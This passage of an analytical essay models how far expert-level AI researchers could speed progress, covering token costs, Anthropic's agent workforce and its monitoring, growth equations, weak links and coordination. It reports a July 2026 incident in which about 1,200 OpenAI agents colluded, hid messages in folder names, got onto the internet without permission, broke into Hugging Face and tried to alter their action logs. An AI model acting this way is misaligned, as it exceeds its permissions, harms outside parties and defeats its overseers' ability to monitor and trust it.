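| Epoch AI, human thinking speed | 19 trillion | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Chan and colleagues | 10 trillion | 500,000 | 20 million |
| Epoch AI, METR's tasks | 19 trillion | 0.8 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Less favourable | 1 trillion | 14 million | 70,000 |

The tenth is only a guess, and a company racing to improve its models might spare much more. But 70,000 workers would be about seven times the staff of the leading AI companies and less than 1 percent of the world's researchers. Even with pessimistic inputs, we should expect expert-level models to greatly enlarge the AI research workforce, but their addition to science as a whole could be anywhere from trivial to enormous.

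The number of workers a model adds may also be misleading. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. A model slightly less capable than a problem requires could therefore contribute nothing to solving it, however many copies a company ran.

### What a researcher-day costs

At $50 per million output tokens, 500,000 tokens cost $25. Epoch AI puts a software engineer's pay at $50 to $100 an hour, or $400 to $800 for an eight-hour day, so the model looks far cheaper.

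With the less favourable inputs, 14 million tokens cost about $700, and the advantage disappears. Neither figure includes input tokens, which cost less each, but an agent reads many of them because it keeps rereading files and its own earlier work. Human checking is also extra. If an engineer paid $100 an hour spends 30 minutes checking each researcher-day of output, that adds $50, twice the cost of the work itself with the more favourable inputs.

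Anthropic reported an experiment on AI safety research that gives a rough idea of real costs. According to the news summary site gentic.news, Claude agents used 800 compute-hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $180 for every eight hours. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed about 23 percent in a week. At $800 a day each, the two researchers would have cost $8,000 for five days. The agents cost more than twice as much but performed much better, at least on a problem with a clear score.

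OpenAI's own agent use shows that token use is a poor measure of useful work. In October, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. If $25 bought a day of a researcher's work, that would equal 96 additional researchers for each median user. For each of the heaviest tenth of users, who used at least $23,000 worth a day, it would equal more than 900.

OpenAI's researchers seem to value the agents far less than that. When the company asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If a team would rather have six people with agents than ten without, each person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without them. Survey answers like this are rough, and a team would presumably give up its least productive members first, but no plausible correction would raise the figure from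 1.7 to 97.

### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Anthropic has given the clearest account of such a workforce in practice. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. Because agents work around the clock, that is equivalent to 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day.

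Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions that month, or about one per agent every 80 seconds. Some were surely trivial, such as opening a file.

If each agent had been as good as a human researcher, Anthropic would have had a research staff many times larger than any AI company has employed. Instead, METR measured a rough doubling in speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, with around 80 percent of the speedup coming from the use of AI. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

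Anthropic employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls. Those who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reports. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may spend more time waiting for experiments to finish.

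The agents mostly worked as assistants. Claude "led" 26 percent of the research and development work in August, meaning it completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic says Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

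The number of running agents is a bad guide to the number of workers added. It could quickly become a better one if the agents improve, since Anthropic already has the computers to run tens of thousands of them. Even then, progress might not rise in proportion to the number of researchers.

### How copies differ from people

For many problems, adding copies of the model would be much like adding people. Laboratories have more data than they have time to analyse, software companies have long lists of known bugs, and few scientists find time to repeat other people's studies. Capable copies would help with all of this.

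But copies have large advantages over people. It takes more than 20 years to raise and educate a researcher, but a company can start another copy of a model as soon as it has a free computer. Computing capacity can grow much faster than a population, and better software lets the same computers support more workers. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware. If those rates continued, a fixed budget would buy 100 times as many AI workers of the same ability after between about eight months and two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. If the AI workers did AI research, they might make the price fall even faster.

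Copies can also work faster than people. If a researcher's day of thinking takes 500,000 tokens, a model writing 100 tokens a second could do it in 83 minutes, and a copy running day and night would do about 17 researcher-days every day. On Chan and colleagues' inputs, the 20 million researchers would therefore be about 1.2 million copies. Those copies would be better than 20 million people for a long proof, where each step depends on the one before, but their speed would make little difference for a million separate bug reports. If a researcher-day takes 5 million tokens instead, a copy needs nearly 14 hours for it and is slower than a person. Experiments take extra time in either case.

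Epoch AI adds that millions of copies could learn from their work and share what they learned. When a person discovers why an experiment keeps failing, most of her colleagues never hear about it. If a copy made the same discovery, a company could put it into every copy's notes or into the training of the next model. Current models are bad at this kind of learning, so they mostly don't have this advantage yet.

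The similarity of the copies is also a weakness. If three people check a design and each independently misses a certain flaw 10 percent of the time, all three will miss it only once in a thousand cases. Three copies of one model may share the same blind spot, in which case all three will miss the flaw almost 10 percent of the time. Copies may also try fewer approaches. In Li's study, most of the AI-written economics papers relied on one method. Twenty million human researchers would disagree about which problems matter and how to study them, and science benefits from that disagreement.

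Copies can also go wrong together in more dangerous ways, by conspiring as newly hired strangers usually wouldn't. Chan and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tests. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of their actions.

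Copies also lack bodies and legal standing. They can plan an experiment but can't pick up a test tube, and they can't hold a medical licence or be a party to a contract. A copy could design a bridge, but a human engineer would have to approve the plans and take responsibility if the bridge collapsed.

All this work needs supervision. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Anthropic relies heavily on automated monitoring, which screens every action its agents take and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see only about 50 of the most serious cases. This monitoring is designed to catch dangerous behaviour and doesn't check whether research results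 are correct.

Anthropic still needs people for that, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. If checking a day's work by one AI researcher takes half an hour, one person can check the work of 16 AI researchers, and 20 million of them would need 1.25 million full-time checkers. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would then have less than five minutes to check each day's work by one AI researcher at the lower figure, and less than 30 seconds at the higher one. Five minutes may be enough for software that has already passed a good set of automatic tests, but it is not enough to judge whether a line of research is worth continuing.

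## What does a large addition of researchers do to progress?

On the added-workforce view, if AI companies added millions of capable researchers, progress would jump and then slow again as the new researchers used up the easier discoveries. Economists get the same result from a standard model of research that long predates GPT-4. But the view could fail if the workforce kept doubling. In the model, technology would then advance almost explosively, even if the AI systems never improved themselves.

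### The idea-production equation

Extra researchers can raise everybody's income because any number of people can use the same idea at once. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million office workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same program once somebody has written it.

In early models of this kind, a fixed number of researchers kept technology growing at a fixed rate forever. Ten times as many researchers would therefore have made it grow ten times as fast, permanently. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this, and proposed a version that fits:

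dA/dt = c × A^(1−b) × L^l

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how much it rises in a year, L is the number of researchers, and c is a constant that sets the units. The exponent l sets how much extra researchers add to progress. If l is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If l is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent b sets how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

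Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g:

g = c × L^l / A^b

More researchers raise growth, and better technology lowers it by using up the easier ideas. Growth can stay steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the top grows at l × n. The bottom grows at b × g. So in the long run:

b × g = l × n, or g = l × n / b

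The long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are, so a single addition of researchers, however large, can't change it.

With b = 3, l = 1 and 3 percent more researchers each year, technology grows by 1 percent a year. These are realistic numbers. According to Jones, research employment in the rich countries, China and Russia together grew by 3.0 percent a year from 2003 to 2018, and new ideas account for about 1 percentage point of annual US growth.

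### How fast do ideas get harder to find?

The value of b comes mainly from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They defined research productivity as a field's yearly rate of improvement divided by the number of researchers working on it. They counted researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of a skilled worker, so a less talented, lower-paid researcher counts for less than a more talented, higher-paid one, and money spent on equipment counts as extra researchers.

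Their best-known case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or 35 percent a year, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tried several ways of choosing which companies' spending to count, and the industry-wide increase ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold.

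Across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth fell somewhat. Research productivity, the amount of growth per unit of research effort, therefore fell 41-fold. At that rate it halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same pace.

Bloom and colleagues calculated b by dividing the rate at which research productivity fell by the rate of progress over the same period. In chips, research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year while chips improved by 35 percent, so b is 0.2. In the economy as a whole, it fell by about 5 percent a year while technology improved by about 1.5 percent, so b is a little over 3. Research productivity fell faster in chips only because chips improved so quickly, with each step forward making the next one only slightly harder.

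One objection is that exponential growth is an odd standard. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had become more than 30 million times as dense by the time of the study, so the latest doubling added vastly more transistors than the first, and it isn't surprising that it took more people. This is a good point about chips, where a researcher today adds far more transistors than one did in 1971. It doesn't hold for the economy as a whole, because when b is above 1, a team of fixed size makes smaller advances every year even in absolute terms.

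The figure for the whole economy is rough, though. It compares American growth with American research spending, but Americans also use ideas from Germany, Japan and China. Jones suspects the statistics undercount research, since they usually leave out the work of starting a new kind of business.

### Ten times as many researchers

Suppose technology is growing by 1 percent a year, with b = 3 and l = 1, and the number of researchers suddenly rises tenfold. Afterwards it grows by 3 percent a year, as before. Growth in technology jumps to 10 percent at once. But at that speed the bottom of the fraction, A³, rises by about 30 percent a year and the top by only 3 percent, so growth starts to fall immediately. After t years it is:

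g = 1% / (1 − 0.9 × e^(−0.03t))

| Years after the jump | Yearly growth of technology | Technology compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | The same |
| 5 | 4.4% | 1.31 times as high |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.49 times |
| 30 | 1.6% | 1.85 times |
| 100 | 1.05% | 2.12 times |
| Eventually | 1% | 2.15 times |

The last row can be calculated without solving the equation year by year. Once growth is back to 1 percent, L/A³ must be back to its old value. There are ten times as many researchers as there would otherwise have been, so A³ must also be ten times as high, which makes A higher by a factor of 2.15, the cube root of ten.

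With a large addition of researchers, the world would make as much progress in the first ten years as it otherwise would have made in 50, and it would end up permanently about 77 years ahead of where it would have been. Growth still wouldn't be explosive, because even on the first day technology would grow at only a third of the explosive rate, and its growth would slow from then on.

A tenfold rise in researchers is also more than the central estimate for AI. Chan and colleagues estimate 20 million AI researchers for one company, which would triple the world's total and eventually raise the level of technology by 44 percent. The low end of their range, 2 million, would raise it by 6 percent, and the high end, 200 million, by 176 percent.

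### Duplication and other complications

These figures assume that l is 1, which means that extra researchers never make each other less productive. Bloom and colleagues chose this value partly because counting researchers by their pay already allows for hiring less talented people. They accept that duplicated work could be a problem if research doubled in a single year, but expect less of it when research grows gradually. Duplication could be a bigger problem with an AI workforce, because it could grow very suddenly and its members might all have the same habits.

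Some evidence suggests that scientists who use AI crowd into the same topics. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 percent. AI may not have caused the threefold difference, because the most productive scientists may have adopted it first. But we would expect the narrowing if many people asked similar systems what to work on.

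Duplication delays the gain but does not reduce its eventual size. Historically, 3 percent more researchers a year went with about 1 percent more technology, which fixes the ratio of l to b but not either number. If l is 0.5, b has to be 1.5 to fit that history. A tenfold rise in researchers then lifts growth to only 3.2 percent, and after ten years technology is 19 percent ahead of the old path, compared with 49 percent without duplication. The eventual gain is still 2.15-fold, because fewer of the easy ideas have been used up.

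The eventual gain depends on the ratio. The table shows this gain for a permanent tenfold rise in researchers, using the working paper's values of b for different fields and keeping l at 1.

| Field | b | Eventual level compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 100,000 times |
| Sales of listed US companies | 1.1 | 8 times |
| Whole US economy | 3.4 | 2 times |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 1.4 to 1.7 times |

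The formula ignores physical limits such as the size of an atom, so chips with 100,000 times as many transistors are unlikely. Still, a tenfold increase in researchers could transform one field and barely change another. An AI company would presumably put copies of its AI to work in fields where b is low. That could make the gain larger than the economy-wide average suggests, at least until those fields ran out of easy ideas too.

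The model also doesn't account for the possibility that many mediocre researchers can't replace one genius. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the model implies some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This objection matters less for the added-workforce view, which assumes models as good as top specialists.

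A harder problem for the added-workforce view is that L, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, includes laboratories and equipment. The 23-fold rise in research effort included more spending on microscopes and test sites as well as on people. Ten times as many AI researchers sharing the existing laboratories would raise L much less than tenfold, because the work that depends on those laboratories would still be slow.

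Organisations may also take time to find good uses for the added researchers. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe a model of what happens when genius suddenly becomes plentiful. At first, much of it goes to waste, because companies have designed their work so that nobody needs to solve unusual problems. Managers who have learned to work around a fault in their factory, for example, won't think to ask for a brilliant engineer. The gain comes later, as managers redesign the work, and its size depends on how many hard problems people want solved.

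### What if the workforce keeps growing?

The examples so far assume that the number of researchers keeps growing by 3 percent a year, but the number of human researchers can't grow that fast indefinitely. Population growth is slowing, and only so many people can leave other jobs for research. Jones calculates that if the population grew by 1 percent a year and nothing else changed, long-run growth in US living standards would fall from 2 percent to 0.3 percent.

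A shrinking research workforce would be worse. If the number of researchers fell by 1 percent a year from now on, the equation implies that technology would never rise more than 59 percent above its present level. Just keeping progress at its present rate might therefore require a steady supply of new AI researchers.

If the workforce L instead doubles every year, steady growth requires A³ to double every year too. Technology, A, then rises each year by a factor of the cube root of 2, or about 1.26, which is 26 percent annual growth for as long as the doubling lasts. This calculation doesn't require AI to improve itself, only that people keep buying enough computers to sustain the doubling.

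Growth would take a while to get that high. Starting from 1 percent, it would pass 10 percent after about four years of doubling. After ten years there would be about 1,000 times as many researchers, and the level of technology would be 3.6 times its starting level, compared with 1.1 times on the old path. The AI workforce also has to be large before its doubling matters much. Starting from 70,000, the less favourable estimate for one company, it would need about seven doublings to match the number of human researchers.

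Epoch AI estimates that the capacity for running AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold a year. If the whole research workforce grew that fast, the formula would give growth of 66 percent a year, more than twice the 30 percent that counts as explosive. The workforce would need to grow only 2.2-fold a year to reach 30 percent. But Epoch AI expects the growth in capacity to slow, and most of the capacity serves customers who use it for something other than research.

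The boom would also end soon after the workforce stopped doubling. If the workforce returned to 3 percent growth after ten years, the extra growth in technology would fall by half within about 17 months. So the added-workforce view depends on the number of AI researchers levelling off before growth becomes explosive, and on better technology not adding to that number by itself. It doesn't require AI researchers to be few or mediocre.

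### Past additions of talent

Research employment in the rich countries, China and Russia rose about 2.3-fold between 1991 and 2018. Under the early models, growth should have more than doubled, but it didn't, and US growth has been slower since about 2003. With b = 3, the formula predicts steady growth of about 1 percent a year over the period, which is close to what happened. Economists chose b to fit much the same history, so this match isn't an independent test of the formula. But the history still counts strongly against the idea that more researchers permanently speed up growth in proportion to their number.

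Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, noted that rising research and schooling should have made growth temporarily high, yet US income per person seemed to follow a steady path. The best explanation is that one temporary boost followed another. In his later accounting, rising population contributes only 0.3 points of the 2 percent yearly growth in income per person since 1950. A growing share of people working in research contributes 0.7 points, more schooling 0.5, better use of talent and other resources 0.3, and more people in paid work 0.2. Most of these sources must run out eventually, since years of schooling, for example, can't increase forever, but together they kept growth up for decades.

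The entry of women and Black Americans into skilled professions is another useful comparison. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62 percent in 2010. Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, finished third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952, but the only job she could get was as a legal secretary. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) used data on jobs and pay to estimate how much the barriers fell between 1960 and 2010, assuming that each group's innate talent relative to white men's stayed the same. It found that better use of talent explained 20 to 40 percent of the growth in market output per person.

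If growth averaged 2 percent a year, that left output in 2010 between 22 and 49 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The middle of that range is close to the eventual gain from tripling the number of researchers. But the gain came about differently, because most doctors and lawyers apply existing knowledge, and many people who entered these professions would otherwise have worked in other jobs. The episode is therefore a better guide to the effects of AI lawyers and accountants than to those of AI researchers. Even that comparison is imperfect, because an AI lawyer adds to the workforce without taking a worker from another job.

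Inventors are a closer match. Women made up less than 3 percent of US inventors on patents in 1976 and less than 12 percent in 2016. Jones cites an estimate that removing the remaining barriers could add up to 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth over the next century. He also considers a case where economic development in China, India and elsewhere triples the number of researchers. The eventual gain is 44 percent, the same as from 20 million AI researchers, because human and AI researchers count equally in the formula.

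Jones assumes that half of this gain would arrive over a century. That would give universities, laboratories and companies time to expand along with the number of researchers, as they did in the past. They wouldn't have that time if AI tripled the research workforce within a few years, so the early jump in the worked examples is much less certain than the eventual gain.

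## What could hold progress back even with top-level AI?

Even with millions of AI researchers, society would still have to wait for clinical trials, build laboratories and get permits. Economists call tasks like these weak links. AI doesn't speed them up, so they limit the output of the whole process. They are the main reason many economists expect very capable AI to have modest effects. But the limit depends on the share of work that people still have to do, and it nearly disappears as that share approaches zero.

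### The arithmetic of weak links

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) model an economy in which machines gradually take over the tasks involved in producing goods and making discoveries. In the model, growth can explode if machines take over all of these tasks. But as long as some essential tasks are hard to improve, they limit growth, however good machines become at the rest.

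The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If it is 1 or more, unlimited output of a single task makes total output unlimited. If it is below 1, total output stays finite. For example, a hospital with infinitely good record-keeping still needs someone to perform surgery.

An elasticity of 0.5 gives an especially simple formula. With many equally important tasks, total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task like this:

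1/Y = the average of 1/Yᵢ

Suppose people are spread evenly over the tasks and each task has an output of 1, so Y is also 1. Then AI makes a share s of the tasks free and unlimited. For those tasks, 1/Yᵢ is zero. If the people at the other tasks carry on as before and nobody joins them, the average is 1 − s, so:

Y = 1/(1 − s)

If the people whose tasks became free move to the remaining ones, each of those has 1/(1 − s) times as many people and produces that much more. The average is now (1 − s) × (1 − s), so:

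Y = 1/(1 − s)²

The table shows how many times output rises. It also gives the results for an elasticity of 0.3, which makes weak links more restrictive.

| Share of tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.5, people stay | Elasticity 0.5, people move | Elasticity 0.3, people stay | Elasticity 0.3, people move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

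If AI did half of all work for free, output would rise only two- to fourfold at an elasticity of 0.5. Going from 90 to 99 percent of work would multiply output by another 10 or 100. So output may rise disappointingly little when a model can do most of a job, then enormously when a slightly better model can do nearly all of it.

The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose AI could do unlimited amounts of half the work, and people had to do the other half. Total research effort would double, or quadruple if all the scientists AI replaced could move to the other half. In the model of research used earlier, with b = 3, technology would eventually be 26 percent better than otherwise, or 59 percent better if the scientists could move. Tripling the number of researchers who can do both halves would make it 44 percent better. In this example, a company that ran 200 million AI researchers instead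 of 20 million would gain little, because the human half would already limit progress.

### How much would automation add to the economy?

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Tonetti estimated these effects for the United States. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP. If AI made all of it free and unlimited and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1 percent at their preferred value of 0.3. They took cognitive labour to be half of all labour, and so a third of GDP. Making it free and unlimited would raise GDP by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3.

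These results look implausibly small, partly because they leave out any use of the freed workers and any new investment. They also measure s by what the tasks cost today. Because software has become so cheap, its share of GDP understates how much we depend on it, but making it even cheaper would save little money. The calculation can't account for software that nobody would have written at today's prices and that makes it possible to do something else in a new way.

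Jones and Tonetti tested the weak-links idea against history. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how much of each one machines did in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks faster than people did at theirs, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. If machines had kept improving but had never taken on new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

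Jones and Tonetti call the ChatGPT measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The historical result therefore depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of when, for example, car factories automated painting. The general point that growth came from giving machines more kinds of work is easier to trust, because even an infinitely fast tractor couldn't have built a car.

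They then simulated the future with a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. In both versions shown in the table, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

| | Machines improve as they have in business generally | Machines improve as they have in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
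| Growth of income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040 |
| Long-run result | About 19% a year, after a very long transition | Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 |

In the first version, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. In the second, income becomes infinite, but only after about 40 years. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means that growth has passed beyond anything the model can describe. The dates aren't forecasts, because the second simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the rate in the first.

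The two versions use the same weak links and differ mainly in how fast machines improve. So although Jones and Tonetti built the model to show how weak links restrain explosive growth, such growth still happens in it if machines improve fast enough. Weak links prevent it permanently only if people must always do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that these could include comforting a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If such work made up 5 percent of tasks forever, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at it, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year.

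In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He thinks that the vast majority of weak links must be removed before growth speeds up much. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises his position as very rapid progress in AI with only a modest effect on growth in the medium term. Jones adds that the dangers could arrive sooner even while weak links delay the benefits, since someone who uses AI to break one essential link, such as the financial system, can do great damage without being good at anything else.

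His example about choosing hypotheses is weaker than his kindergarten example, because a model that couldn't choose good hypotheses wouldn't count as a top researcher.

### Tasks that intelligence can't hurry

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei lists five limits on what even very intelligent AI could achieve. Some work can't be rushed, because cells take time to divide and machines take time to build. Some fields lack data, as in particle physics, where a cleverer theorist can't replace a new accelerator. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for even a very intelligent being to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and people's willingness to take part in trials also limit progress, and no intelligence can break the laws of physics.

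Amodei still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a speedup of about ten times. He thought these limits would constrain AI heavily at first, and that AI would gradually find ways around them, for example by designing experiments that need fewer animals or less time. By the formula above, with an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold speedup requires AI to do 90 percent of the work if people stay at their tasks, or 68 percent if they all move to what is left. Either share is a lot to assume for biology, where so much of the work happens at a laboratory bench or in a clinic. A tenfold speedup is also far from unlimited progress, so someone who accepts Amodei's estimate can still hold the added-workforce view.

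The economist Tyler Cowen sees people and institutions as the bigger constraint. Universities, hospitals and government offices change slowly even when better methods are available, and they make up a large part of a rich economy. In 2025 he guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point to yearly growth. A rise from 2 to 2.5 percent would be hard to notice in any single year, but after 40 years incomes would be about 22 percent higher than they would otherwise have been.

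Cowen's guess lies between two more formal estimates for the next decade that Jones and Tonetti cite. Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and got 0.7. Bazzichi and colleagues explain that Acemoglu's figure is so low because he assumed that companies could profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and that AI would save less on complicated tasks than on the easy ones researchers had studied. Those assumptions were reasonable for the models of 2024 but don't fit an AI that matches top specialists at most tasks, so his estimate is of little use for predicting what such an AI would do.

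Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a new method takes a long time to change the economy even after it works. Somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings so that each machine could have its own motor and stand where the work required it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and more slowly where a mistake could kill someone.

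The comparison with electricity is imperfect because an AI as good as a leading industrial engineer could draw up the new factory layout, write the software and train the staff, which an electric motor couldn't do. But it couldn't make the owner trust the plan, persuade a union or get a safety regulator to approve it. Much of the delay in electrifying factories also came from waiting for old buildings to wear out, which intelligence wouldn't speed up.

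Some work will remain human because customers want it to be. One example, from a Dwarkesh Podcast discussion with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, is people who want a human barista to make their coffee. Work like this can keep people employed, but it does little to slow technology because discoveries don't depend on it. The discussion also raised the possibility that the human part of the economy would keep shrinking as a share of the whole, since trade between machines involves no preference for human work.

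Competition could slow progress by changing which discoveries companies pursue. In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, a company chooses between combining similar ideas, which is easy, and combining very different ones, which is risky but leads to more important inventions. AI makes the difficult combinations easier, but it also helps rivals replace an invention sooner, so each invention earns money for less time. As AI takes over more research tasks, companies at first become more ambitious, but past a certain point they can switch to small, safe improvements. Knowledge may still grow faster, because the small improvements arrive more often. The model is theoretical and produces this switch only under specific conditions.

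### Can millions of copies work together?

The estimates of an AI workforce multiply the output of one copy by the number of copies. That works for a million separate bug reports, but on one large project the copies have to divide the work, pass it on without losing anything important, and notice each other's mistakes.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, treat this ability, which they call coordination, as separate from competence, meaning skill at particular tasks. All three work at Google DeepMind, and they also presented the argument in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* Their main example is a small economy with coders and writers. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. The work needs both skills, so a person's overall competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

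2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8

A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 4 on both would be more than twice as competent as any single coder or writer, but a group of its copies would still score 4, below the human team. Imas and colleagues call this human advantage "mosaic intelligence". People have different strengths and can cover for each other, while copies of one model all have the same gaps. Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) reports some support for the idea from a test of 100 people in six subjects, in which pairs with complementary skills did 32 percent better than random pairs.

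This advantage would shrink against a model that matched top people at both skills, since an AI that scored 9 and 9 would beat the mixed team easily. Coordination would then matter more. In the example, each worker has a coordination score c, and output per worker is highest when a company has this many members:

best size = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

Human specialists in the example score 0.75, which makes the best organisation size six members. Above that, the time lost to meetings and misunderstandings outweighs the gain from dividing the work. A score of 0.9 raises the best size to between 16 and 17, and 0.99 raises it to 174. At 1 the limit disappears, and a larger organisation always produces more per member. As with the weak-link formula, the gains are slow at first and then rise sharply as the score nears 1. Imas and colleagues admit that the formula's exact form is somewhat arbitrary, so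 the overall pattern matters more than the specific numbers.

They distinguish four kinds of AI by these two abilities. The last column shows the model's results, which they stress are scenarios, not forecasts.

| Kind of AI | Skill at tasks | Coordination | What happens to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the average person, but not above the best person at everything | Below the threshold | Teams of complementary people can still win, and company sizes change little |
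| Supercompetent | Above every person | Below the threshold or exactly at it | Companies produce more with fewer workers |
| Supercooperative | Like minimal AGI | Above the threshold | A few very large AI companies can suddenly displace small ones in big markets |
| Superintelligence | Above every person | Above the threshold | Both kinds of change |

The forecast about GPT-5 and GPT-6 concerned only skill. A model could fulfil it completely and still be at or below the coordination threshold, in which case the view of AI as an added workforce would describe its effects fairly well. Above the threshold, 20 million copies might achieve things that 20 million people never could. Imas concludes that researchers should track coordination more closely, since most benchmarks test one model working alone. He also expects AI to affect wages before employment or market structure, so steady employment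 figures don't rule out an economic effect.

Current models are probably well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which teams of language-model agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, because they misunderstood each other, lost information when handing over work or failed to check it properly. In another 2025 study, adding agents made results 39 to 70 percent worse on planning tasks where each step depended on the last. The models in these studies are now old, but the problem has persisted in newer ones. When OpenAI trains agents to work in groups, they easily fall into working alone.

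OpenAI put 10,000 agents on an open mathematical problem for 88 hours, Infobae reports, but OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he wouldn't give the number of agents even 10 percent of the credit. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam finds the same pattern in published experiments, where running more agents solves many problems sooner but the gain shrinks very quickly on harder ones. He acknowledges that there are few experiments so far.

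The break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence on the other side. Nobody had designed a way for those agents to cooperate, but they hid messages in folder names and about 700 of them divided up the attack. Infobae points out that they had a fixed goal and could see at once whether each attempt had worked, and that even then they got in each other's way. A research programme rarely offers such quick feedback. Still, the agents worked out how to organise themselves without being asked, so it is risky to assume that poor coordination will last.

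### More code, fewer extra products

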